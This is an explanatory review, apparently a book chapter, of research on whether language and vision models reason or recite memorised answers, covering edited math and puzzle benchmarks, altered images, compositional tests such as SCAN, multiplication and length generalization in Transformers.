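| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The version that keeps the method is a useful control because it shows that a small change to the text is not enough to cause the large drop. It cannot show that the drop comes from reusing the old method, because the students often made the new problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large to try every case. Even a solver that recognised the change at once would get more of these problems wrong.

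The errors are therefore better evidence than the scores. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit side by side is 1/12. The edited problem gives the three a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must then be in the middle, which is true of one in three orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited problem right in ten of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten errors, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

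Another edit changed a question so that it asked for only the smallest whole number that solves an equation, instead of all of them. In five of 20 attempts, OpenAI's o1-mini found both solutions, 10 and 13, and gave both as its answer. The mistake is easy to trace to the original question, but the model evidently can follow the new instruction, since it answered correctly in the other 15 attempts.

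Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40 per cent) and five of Claude's (25 per cent) to memorised methods. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of errors on the problems needing a new method repeated the original problem's answer, so recall of stored answers explains few of the failures. Using the old method on the new problem explains more, but the experimenters had to read each solution to detect it.

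Showing a model the original problem with its solution supplied useful mathematics for some problems but misled the model on others, and most models gained less than five points overall. Nearly every model improved on the versions that could still be solved with the original method.

### Puzzles with one altered condition

The largest drops come from easier questions. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to collect children's puzzles and brainteasers in Chinese and change a phrase or so in each. The resulting benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. In one original problem, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

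OpenAI's o1 scored 86 per cent on the original text problems and 30 per cent on the edited ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86 to 23, and the average drop across all models was 52 percentage points. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering did better than the others on the original problems but no better on the edited ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite solutions instead of reasoning.

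Part of the gap comes from how the test was built. Its original problems were chosen because leading models already handled them well, but the edited problems were not filtered this way, so scores were likely to fall somewhat whether the models were reasoning or reciting. In the car problem, the Chinese wording is clear, but the English translation says the edited cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars about to meet. This makes o1's failure on the English version weak evidence of recitation.

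Problems without a solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance, were the hardest. No model recognised more than 14 per cent of them as unsolvable. School problems nearly always have an answer, so a solver that has learned to expect one will give one even when none exists. This heuristic differs from reciting the solution to a particular puzzle, although both lead to the same wrong answer about the cars.

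### Extra legs and extra stripes

Wrong answers are easier to predict with images of familiar things, because the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog, is common knowledge. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models that accept pictures, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1. They added a leg to 91 animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, altered flags, removed chess pieces and drew game boards with one row too many or too few. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

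All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had specified in advance. Accuracy on the animals was 2.1 per cent. The overall average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51 per cent, close to guessing. Without these questions, the average drops to 11.4 per cent.

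The perfect score on unaltered images does not show that the models can count, since a model that ignored the legs would also answer four. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model, and the classifier told altered from normal leg counts with 95 per cent accuracy. Outsiders cannot inspect that component in the five commercial models, so the result presumably comes from other models. It suggests that a model can receive the information about the extra leg and still answer from habit.

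Removing the background from the images raised accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent and reduced the rate of the predicted wrong answer, the familiar number, from 76 to 35 per cent. Since the second change is about twice as large as the first, many answers moved from the familiar number to some other wrong number, which suggests weak counting as well as reliance on memory. Models trained specifically to count averaged only 36 per cent on the altered images, while people working under a time limit scored between 45 and 96 per cent.

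For one group of images, Vo and colleagues drew new grids with no familiar subject. The number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22 per cent of the time, and 43 per cent of their answers fitted the pattern around it. The grids were new, so the models' expectation cannot have come from memory of them. A model using this kind of heuristic answers with what usually goes with the surroundings, whether it learned the association in training or from the picture.

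On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as models wrote out more reasoning, then fell as the reasoning got longer still. Vo and colleagues also report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, which were new when they revised the study. Image models have improved since then, so the scores don't reflect how current systems perform.

### Typing errors, missed heuristics and published questions

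As with the problem that redefined average speed, a solver may take the edit for a misprint and answer the question the writer seems to have meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average gap shrank only from 52 to 47 points, but o1 improved from 30 to 41 per cent and GPT-4.5 from 27 to 37. Silent correction therefore explains a fair part of the failure for some models. The test was imperfect, because telling a model that a problem is correct can suggest that it has a solution. With the instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems also fell from 82 to 44 per cent, as models began to raise trivial objections to ordinary wording.

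An edit to a picture is less likely than an edit to text to be taken for an accidental error, although a viewer might still take a fifth leg for a flaw in the image. When Vo and colleagues gave models examples of altered animals labeled with the correct counts, accuracy did not improve, and some reasoning models' outputs included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

The experimenter also has to guess the heuristic beforehand. HANS can expose a solver that relies on shared words but not one that relies on something else, and a solver that passes may be using another narrow rule that happens to give the right answers. For example, a habit of recommending the cautious option passes the original car wash question. The gift-card version catches that habit, but someone had to think of adding it. When the guess is wrong, as it was for most errors in MATH-Perturb that did not repeat the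 old answer, a failure shows little more than a drop in accuracy would.

Finally, an edited question can itself become familiar once it is published. Millions of people may have seen the car-wash question, and a model trained on web text from after February 2026 may have learned that the answer is "drive". Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their scores. Their paired questions reduce the problem, because a model that had only learned to connect car washes with driving would also wrongly answer "drive" when the errand is to buy a gift card. The pairs are now public too, so a later model could learn both answers.

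## New combinations of known parts

A child who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can follow the instruction "skip twice" the first time she hears it. Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts that the learner has met separately. To test for it, experimenters train a system on every part but only some of the combinations, then test it on the rest. Only the arrangement is unfamiliar, so the system does not have to notice a trap or follow an unusual rule. A table of stored answers would have no answer for a combination it had never received, so many researchers have treated success as a sign that the system applies rules to the parts.

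### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the ability to understand new combinations of known parts to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They began by observing that some abilities come only in groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

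*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains why this favours rules. A system that works with symbols stores the first sentence as something like *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *I* stands for introducing and *a*, *b* and *c* for the three people. This requires *I*, *a*, *b* and *c* to be separate pieces, which the system can also combine to form *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*). The inference to "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" also works for every name, because it replaces whatever name fills the first place. A neural network could instead represent the whole sentence as a single pattern of activity with no separate part for each name, and then understanding one sentence would not guarantee understanding the other.

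Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, since it might implement a symbol system, but they objected that being a network would not explain why it did. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the objection with a language of four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of all four handles the language perfectly, but a list could just as easily contain only three, so it does not explain why every speaker has all four. The lookup table for two-digit sums has the same limitation. Paul Smolensky, a leading opponent of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, agreed that symbol systems are automatically systematic and that networks need considerable ingenuity to become so. Failure on new combinations therefore counts against a system more clearly than success supports the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

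### A word learned alone

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the thought experiment into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump around right" means making a right turn and then a jump, four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time.

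The division of the commands into training and test sets is called a split. These are three of the splits, with the accuracy of the best network on each, in per cent:

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8 |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and every command without it | All longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3 |
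| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and every command without it | All longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2 |

In the last split, the networks were trained on "run twice", "walk around left" and thousands of similar commands, but could not carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni attribute the different result for "turn left" to the contexts in which each action appeared in training. The left-turn action was also part of the response to "walk left" and many other commands, while the jumping action appeared only as the response to "jump".

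The network did well on "turn left", but its errors were odd. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to imagine in a person who understands the words.

### Passing without rules and failing with them

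SCAN's grammar produces only 102 different phrases, and every command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after" (102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910). A solver that stored the translation of each phrase and knew how to join two of them would get every command right without any rule for "twice" or "around". It would pass the random split as long as every phrase appeared in training. Lake and Baroni's networks reached 93 per cent accuracy after seeing only 4 per cent of the commands. This is weaker evidence of generalization than it sounds, because even a training set half that size contained every phrase needed in the test, eight times on average.

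The same phrase table would score about 4 per cent on the "jump" split, because it would lack 20 of the 21 phrases that contain the word. It would get right only commands such as "jump and run opposite right", which join the one stored "jump" phrase to another stored phrase. The network Lake and Baroni examined got only two composed commands right, both of this kind. On the "turn left" split the table would score 33 per cent, because the only new phrases are "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice". How much can be learned from a split therefore depends on the size of the pieces it withholds.

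Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found a subtler shortcut. A network can translate SCAN commands almost word by word, because each action hardly depends on the ones before it. They removed the connection that fed the network its previous action. On "turn left", the cut network scored 90.8 per cent and the intact one 59.1. They then reversed the task, so that the network had to produce commands from actions. The cut network scored 16.9 per cent and the intact one 55.9. They conclude that a good SCAN score does not imply strong generalization. The reversed task is more demanding, though, because the network has to keep track of what it has already written, so failing it does not prove that the cut network produced its SCAN answers without rules.

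A solver can also fail the "jump" split even if its rules are fully general. Suppose a program has a list of verbs and a rule that "X twice" means doing X two times, for any verb X. From the single pairing of "jump" with its action, the program cannot determine whether "jump" is a verb like "walk" or a complete utterance like "hello". Bastings and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data shows that it is a verb. Lake and Baroni also conceded that the test may be too opaque for a model.

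If this excuse were right and the network lacked only the word's class, one example such as "jump twice" would supply it and the score would rise to nearly 100 per cent. Lake and Baroni's network reached 38.3 per cent after eight composed examples and 88.4 after 32. Bastings and colleagues, who chose the moment to stop training more carefully, raised one network from 12.5 per cent to 58.2 with a single example and to 99.6 with 32. The networks therefore needed more than the word's class, but they did not store combinations one at a time, since 32 examples were enough for high scores on a test of over 7,000 commands.

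The "jump" test puts a new word into familiar patterns, while other tests cover different kinds of composition. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) uses a split in which "around" and "right" both occur in training but never together. COGS, a set of tests in which the system translates English sentences into logical formulas, has 18 types with familiar structures and three with new ones. CFQ, a collection of database questions, keeps the frequencies of individual parts nearly equal in training and test but makes their combinations as different as possible. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) distinguishes five properties: recombining known parts, coping with greater length, treating synonyms alike, building a phrase's meaning only from its immediate parts, and applying a rule even to its exceptions. A system that succeeds on one of these may fail on the others.

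### Practice at learning new languages

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) argues that a network can acquire the missing ability through practice. Lake and Baroni first taught 25 people an invented language from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then asked them to interpret ten new instructions. Four words each stood for a coloured circle, including "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. Three other words were functions. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, "blicket" places the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. The fourth colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, like "jump".

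The network was a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small exercises, each with its own randomly generated language. The input held some examples from that language and a new instruction, and the network had to work out the meanings from the examples. After training, its parameters stayed fixed. The language used with people was not among the training languages. These are the results, in per cent:

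| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the word order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The network's figures come from answers sampled in proportion to their probability. When it always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. The network came from the most systematic of ten training runs. The similarity between its errors and people's is less impressive than the similarity between their scores, because Lake and Baroni had mixed wrong answers of these kinds into the training data, at roughly the rates they had seen in people.

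Lake and Baroni used a related method to cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" split from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent. During training they kept changing which word had which meaning, which in effect showed the network that words of the same type are interchangeable, information that was missing from the original split. This training did not help with longer outputs in SCAN or new sentence structures in COGS, and the error rate was 100 per cent in both cases.

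### Small changes to the invented language

Lake and Baroni presented these results as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that even the network's behaviour falls short. They tested the version trained only on correct answers, which had generalized best. They kept the language and the examples but generated 100 new instructions at random, and ran each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 instructions, under some for 24 and under none for 25.

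One of the failures had the form "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", with English names for the functions and yellow as the colour that the examples showed only alone. The correct answer is three yellows followed by red, yellow, red, which the network gave for 46 per cent of the assignments. For another 24 per cent it gave an answer that Goodale and Mascarenhas attribute to a different but possible grouping of the words, and for 30 per cent its answer fitted no reading. In Lake and Baroni's own test, the network got the nearly identical "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice" right. But the correct answer there is six yellow circles however the words are grouped, so a solver that muddled the order of the parts would still pass.

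Accuracy on the red-and-yellow instruction also depended on which colour the examples had shown alone. It was 62 per cent when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised both figures but left a gap of more than 30 points. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a procedure that simply put them in the right places would work equally well with any colour.

The last change was to the function that repeats a colour three times. In the training languages, functions always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though accuracy fell as the number rose and training examples became rarer. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. With such a rule among the examples, it could not even copy an answer given in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network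 without functions of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included shorter and longer outputs.

The reply shows that a perfect score on ten instructions greatly overstated how general the network's procedure was. Lake and Baroni had said practice would not extend to concepts outside the range of the training languages, so the failure at nine was expected. The gap at four is more damaging because it lies inside that range. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that the training neither guarantees systematic behaviour nor explains it where it emerges, which is closer to the original 1988 complaint. An earlier critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), also reported examples in which the network failed to compose.

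Other parts of the 2023 result still hold. The network was right on about half of the new instructions under every assignment, in a language it had not practised, and stored answers cannot explain that. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* likewise reports that practice across many tasks let a network handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. The reply also did not retest the "jump" result. The comparison with people remains open, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test anyone on their new instructions. They suspect that people would do better, and it would be strange if someone could repeat a circle eight times but not nine. But people made mistakes on a fifth of the original instructions, so they would probably get some of the 100 new ones wrong too.

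### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Long multiplication also combines known parts, since it needs only one-digit products, additions and carries. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each calculation as a graph. Its points are the input digits and every partial result, and arrows run from each point to the results that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the solver multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6. It then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts 34 in front of the 3 to make 343.

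The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain of steps from the inputs to the answer. Here that chain has five steps: multiply, carry, add, take the last digit, and join. The width is roughly the number of partial results the solver has to hold in parallel. Both increase as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25.

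In the first half of 2023, GPT-4 got 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT 55 per cent. Accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications that required up to nine one-digit products. It was nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes and did far worse on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on fully written-out steps, and when they continued training long after the scores had stopped improving. Because GPT-3 received several digits as a single token, which might have caused the errors, they also trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit. It failed even on three-digit numbers.

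Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of calculations seen in training rather than applying the rules. Failure on larger multiplications is not enough to show this, because those problems are longer as well as new. The paper also proves that a solver with a fixed chance of error at every independent step becomes almost certain to fail as the number of steps grows, but this is equally true of a person who applies the rules and occasionally slips. Errors at a fixed rate do not fully explain the scores, however. If independent errors in the nine digit products of a three-digit multiplication caused GPT-4's 59 per cent score, it would still get about 23 per cent of five-digit problems right, which is more than it did.

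### Pieces seen in training

Partly correct answers give more direct evidence. Dziri and colleagues calculate the fraction by which knowing a few input digits *X* reduces uncertainty about one answer digit *Y*. This is (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, giving a value of 1. Their first digits give about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. The models often got these outer digits right even when the answer as a whole was wrong, as a solver with narrow rules for the ends would. But a solver that used long multiplication and made slips would also do best at the ends, because the last digit needs only one product and an error in a middle column seldom changes the first digit.

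Dziri and colleagues took each partial result in a model's written working, together with every step leading to it, and counted how often that piece occurred in the training data. Pieces from correct answers occurred significantly more often than pieces from wrong answers. They see this as a sign of pattern matching.

The comparison is flawed because the pieces come from the model's own working. If the matching includes the numbers in a piece, as it appears to, a mistaken step such as 7 × 6 = 48 can never match anything in the correct training data. Wrong answers would then have lower counts whatever procedure the model used. Counting the pieces of the correct working for every problem would avoid this. Even then, lower counts for wrong answers might only mean that frequent practice makes a general procedure more reliable on some steps, much as people multiply by 5 more accurately than by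 7.

When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3 per cent of its correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. If the model had got these answers from its written steps, the errors would normally have carried through to the end. It therefore often reached the answer some other way, but the result does not show whether it recalled the answer or calculated it differently.

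### Multiplication after 2023

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested whether models could multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any working. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 per cent right. Some commercial models that solve long multiplications may be using a calculator or a program.

Training method matters at least as much as size. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Two-layer and twelve-layer networks trained only on questions and answers both got less than 1 per cent right. They also trained a two-layer network on examples with the intermediate steps written out, removing a few more steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. This network got 100 per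 cent right without writing out any steps. The same design can therefore fail or succeed at multiplication depending on how it is trained, which weakens the suggestion in *Faith and Fate* that Transformers may be inherently limited at it.

Bai and colleagues also find that the failing network's internal activity held a much less accurate record of the running column totals than the successful network's. If columns are counted from the right, starting at zero, the total for column *k* is the sum of all products *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from the column before. A solver therefore needs every earlier product to be sure of a middle digit. The failing network learned the first three digits from the right and the leftmost one, but never the four in between. Here, getting only the outer digits right did reflect an incomplete procedure rather than slips. Requiring a network to predict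 the running totals during training also led to perfect accuracy, without any written steps.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single line. If the one-digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Tracking distant digits would then be an auxiliary demand of the format, and a model that can do each step of the multiplication could still fail at it.

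Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small language models on 16,991 multiplications. In small Qwen models, most wrong digits in the lower columns were still correctly odd or even, whereas randomly chosen wrong digits would be only four times in nine. In the higher columns, the errors were more often carries that were off by one. The models seem to keep some information about a digit even when they get it wrong, which fits neither a simple failure to recall a stored product nor a general procedure with random slips.

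## Longer inputs than those seen in training

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on small multiplications and tested it on larger ones. Other researchers have used the same design on simpler tasks, usually with small networks trained from scratch so that they know exactly which lengths were in the training data. They train on problems up to length *n*, test on longer ones and plot accuracy against length.

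Length tests assume that an algorithm works the same way on inputs of any length. The accuracy of a system that adds column by column should therefore stay level as sums grow longer than *n*, or keep declining at the same slow rate if the system sometimes makes mistakes. By contrast, a lookup table's accuracy collapses just beyond its longest entry.

### Counting the ones

The parity of a row of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. To find it for a row of any length, one can start with "even", read from left to right, and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four sizes of the language model LaMDA, which means they trained the finished models further, using only parity examples of 10 to 21 bits. The models did almost perfectly on those lengths and much worse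 on longer rows of up to 40 bits. The largest, with 64 billion parameters, was hardly better at longer rows than the smallest, with 244 million.

In a further experiment, every row had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. The models scored 100 per cent inside the training range and about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, outside it. Since all the rows were the same length, length cannot explain this failure. Outside the range, accuracy swung between zero and nearly 100 per cent, because the models tended to give one answer to rows of mostly 1s and the other to rows of mostly 0s. Occasional slips would not produce a score of zero on a question with two possible answers. Anil and colleagues conclude that the models count all the 1s at once and then convert the count into an answer, and a conversion learned for counts from 10 to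 20 does not help with a count of 25.

The models also tended to work in parallel on short programs that set variables to true or false. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines handled longer ones when the answer depended on a short chain of earlier lines. Experimenters therefore have to decide what "length" means for a task, since adding lines and adding dependent steps can give different results.

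### The code for position 41

A Transformer takes in all the tokens of its input at once, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. Most designs add a position code to show the order. The simplest kind gives each position its own list of numbers, which start out random and change during training. If no training input is longer than 40 tokens, training never adjusts the code for position 41, so, as *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) points out, that code is still random when a longer input arrives.

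Suppose a network has learned column addition correctly, including carries, and uses position codes to find the two digits that belong in the same column. On a sum that runs past position 40, the longest length in its training data, it looks for digits using codes that have no learned meaning and gets the answer wrong. Its accuracy collapses just beyond that length, as a lookup table's would, even though it adds and carries correctly. Any procedure that uses the code for position 41 fails in the same way.

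Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured how much the choice of position code affects performance on longer inputs. They trained otherwise identical networks, with four kinds of position code and with none, on ten tasks including addition, sorting, parity and SCAN. For the tasks whose data they generated themselves, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. They could not include learned codes for single positions, which do not exist beyond the training length, so they used a fixed formula that gives a code for any position.

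Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on the lengths they had trained on. On longer inputs, the networks without any position code ranked best, level with or ahead of those using T5's relative bias, which depends only on the distance between two tokens and treats all large distances alike. The formula and the rotary code, a popular choice in large language models, did poorly. The comparison uses average ranks over the ten tasks, which don't show how large the differences were.

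A network without a position code can still infer the order of tokens, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a token averages evenly over these tokens, a marker at the start of the text makes up half of the average at position 2, a third at position 3 and so on, and the network can recover the position from that share.

The experiment shows that a network's score on long inputs depends partly on a design choice that has little to do with the task. If the position codes are to blame, the failure should disappear once training covers every code. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) covers them by giving short training sequences codes drawn at random, in increasing order, from a much longer range. In one of its tasks, a network trained on sequences of up to 40 reached high accuracy on lengths from 41 to 500.

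Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used another way to train every position code, packing many short problems into one long input and shifting them along it. The models could then count and sort on longer problems than those in training. On parity and addition, they did no better than chance when problems were only five tokens longer, so untrained codes don't fully explain the failures on longer inputs.

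### Programs that suit a Transformer

Hattie Zhou and colleagues use RASP, a programming language for the kind of computation a Transformer can perform, to explain the difference between the tasks. A RASP program has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their stricter version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers and very simple operations on positions. A program may check which of two positions comes first or move to a neighbouring one, but it may not calculate the middle of the input.

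They conjecture that a Transformer trained to near-perfection is likely to handle longer inputs under three conditions. A single network must be able to do the task at every length, its procedure must be a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing elsewhere. They tried seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Longer inputs |
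|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent item | Yes | Perfect with ten or more extra items |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Trained to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a list made of two symbols | No | Fails |
| Add two numbers | No | Chance |
| Parity | No | Chance |

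The two copying tasks illustrate the theory because they share the same instruction, but only copying without repeats has a procedure that suits the network. To copy a list without repeats, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original list and write whatever came after it there. This works at any length. In a list such as *a b a b a*, the last symbol written occurs several times, so the network has to keep track of its exact place.

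The conjecture also suggests how to make hard tasks easier. To add two numbers, a network has to find matching digits, and the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the columns to its right. Hattie Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits by column, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, and had the network write the answer from right to left, as b1a9. Most networks trained on such sums with more than 40 digits got 50-digit sums right, even when a carry ran through every column, as in 381 + 619. The labels remove the need to track position, much as running code did for GPT-4 in the letter puzzles. Here too, it is debatable whether the labels remove an auxiliary demand or supply part of the procedure.

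Labels alone were enough for random sums with answers written in the usual order, but these networks failed completely on sums with long carries. A simple shortcut would produce this pattern. Suppose a solver works out each digit from only that column and the three to its right. It cannot detect a carry from further away when each of those three columns adds up to exactly 9. With random digits, this happens once in a thousand times, and a carry arrives in half of those cases, so the solver gets one digit in 2,000 wrong and about 98 per cent of random 50-digit sums right.

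A shortcut that uses only nearby digits can work equally well at any length, so a test on longer random sums would rarely expose it. Length tests therefore need problems whose answers depend on distant parts of the input. When Hattie Zhou and colleagues trained networks on sums with carry chains of every length, the networks learned to add in the usual order and also succeeded on long carries.

The evidence for the negative side of the conjecture is weaker, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Hattie Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L to predict results and do not claim that trained networks contain these programs, although they report some evidence of this for counting. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a doubt about the positive side. It suggests that a large network begins with a chaotic mixture of computations, so a short program may exist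 but not be easy to learn.

### How long the training inputs must be

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved much of the conjecture. It uses a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can check brackets nested up to four deep by verifying that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between zero and four and ends at zero. The theorem concerns an idealized learner that fits every input up to length *n* perfectly and prefers simple networks. If a C-RASP program can do the task, this learner also gets longer inputs right once *n* is large enough.

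Contrary to the ranking by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the framework predicts that a code for each position is more useful than no position codes, and its experiments support this. The framework paper attributes the conflict partly to Kazemnejad and colleagues having trained codes for only the first stretch of positions.

The theorem gives no value for *n*. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, supply one for simple networks. They show that for any long input there is a short one on which two given networks behave almost the same. If a network responds only to the proportions of the letters, for instance, a text with 600 *a*s and 400 *b*s affects it like one with three *a*s and two *b*s. Two networks that agree on all short inputs must then nearly agree on long ones. For one-layer networks, the sufficient length is of the order of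 the larger of

2^(*p*/γ) and *L*²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between attention scores, *L* a measure of the size of the network's weights, Δ the number of positions after which the network's codes repeat, |Σ| the number of symbols, τ the distance over which exact position matters, and ε the allowed error. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second expression by 64. This is an upper limit, and many tasks will need much shorter training inputs.

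Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no such formula is possible for C-RASP in general. For any equation in whole numbers, they construct a program that accepts a text only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. On texts too short to contain a solution, that program gives the same answers as one that rejects everything. The smallest solution of *x*² − 61*y*² = 1 with *y* above zero has *x* = 1,766,319,049, so training on every text of up to a billion letters would not separate the two programs. Mathematicians have proved that no method can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, so nobody can calculate a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs that need only two layers.

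The result also limits what testing can show. Even if such a network agrees with the correct rule on every input up to some length, an experimenter cannot in general be sure that it agrees on longer ones. Real networks calculate with fixed precision, and for these Yang and colleagues do find a length up to which testing is enough, though it grows exponentially with the size of the program. Both results concern the worst programs in a large class, and neither shows that addition in particular is this hard to test.

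### Writing out the steps

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write the running parity after each bit in a row, but the models still failed on rows longer than those in training. Padding the problems with dummy symbols, so that all had the same number of tokens and the relevant bit was always the same distance away, helped only somewhat. When a row was too long, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which suggests that the extra bits made it harder to pick out the one they needed.

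Examples in the prompt worked better. Anil and colleagues turned parity into a story about people who do or don't flip a coin, and gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few short examples with the steps written out. Without any fine-tuning, the model followed the pattern with fair accuracy for up to 20 people. When they also fine-tuned it on prompts of this kind, its error rate per step stayed about the same along the chain, as one would expect from a solver that applies the right steps with occasional mistakes. In models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt, the error rate per step rose abruptly once the problems exceeded the training length. The coin experiment controls length less well than the others, because LaMDA's original training text contained long passages of many kinds.

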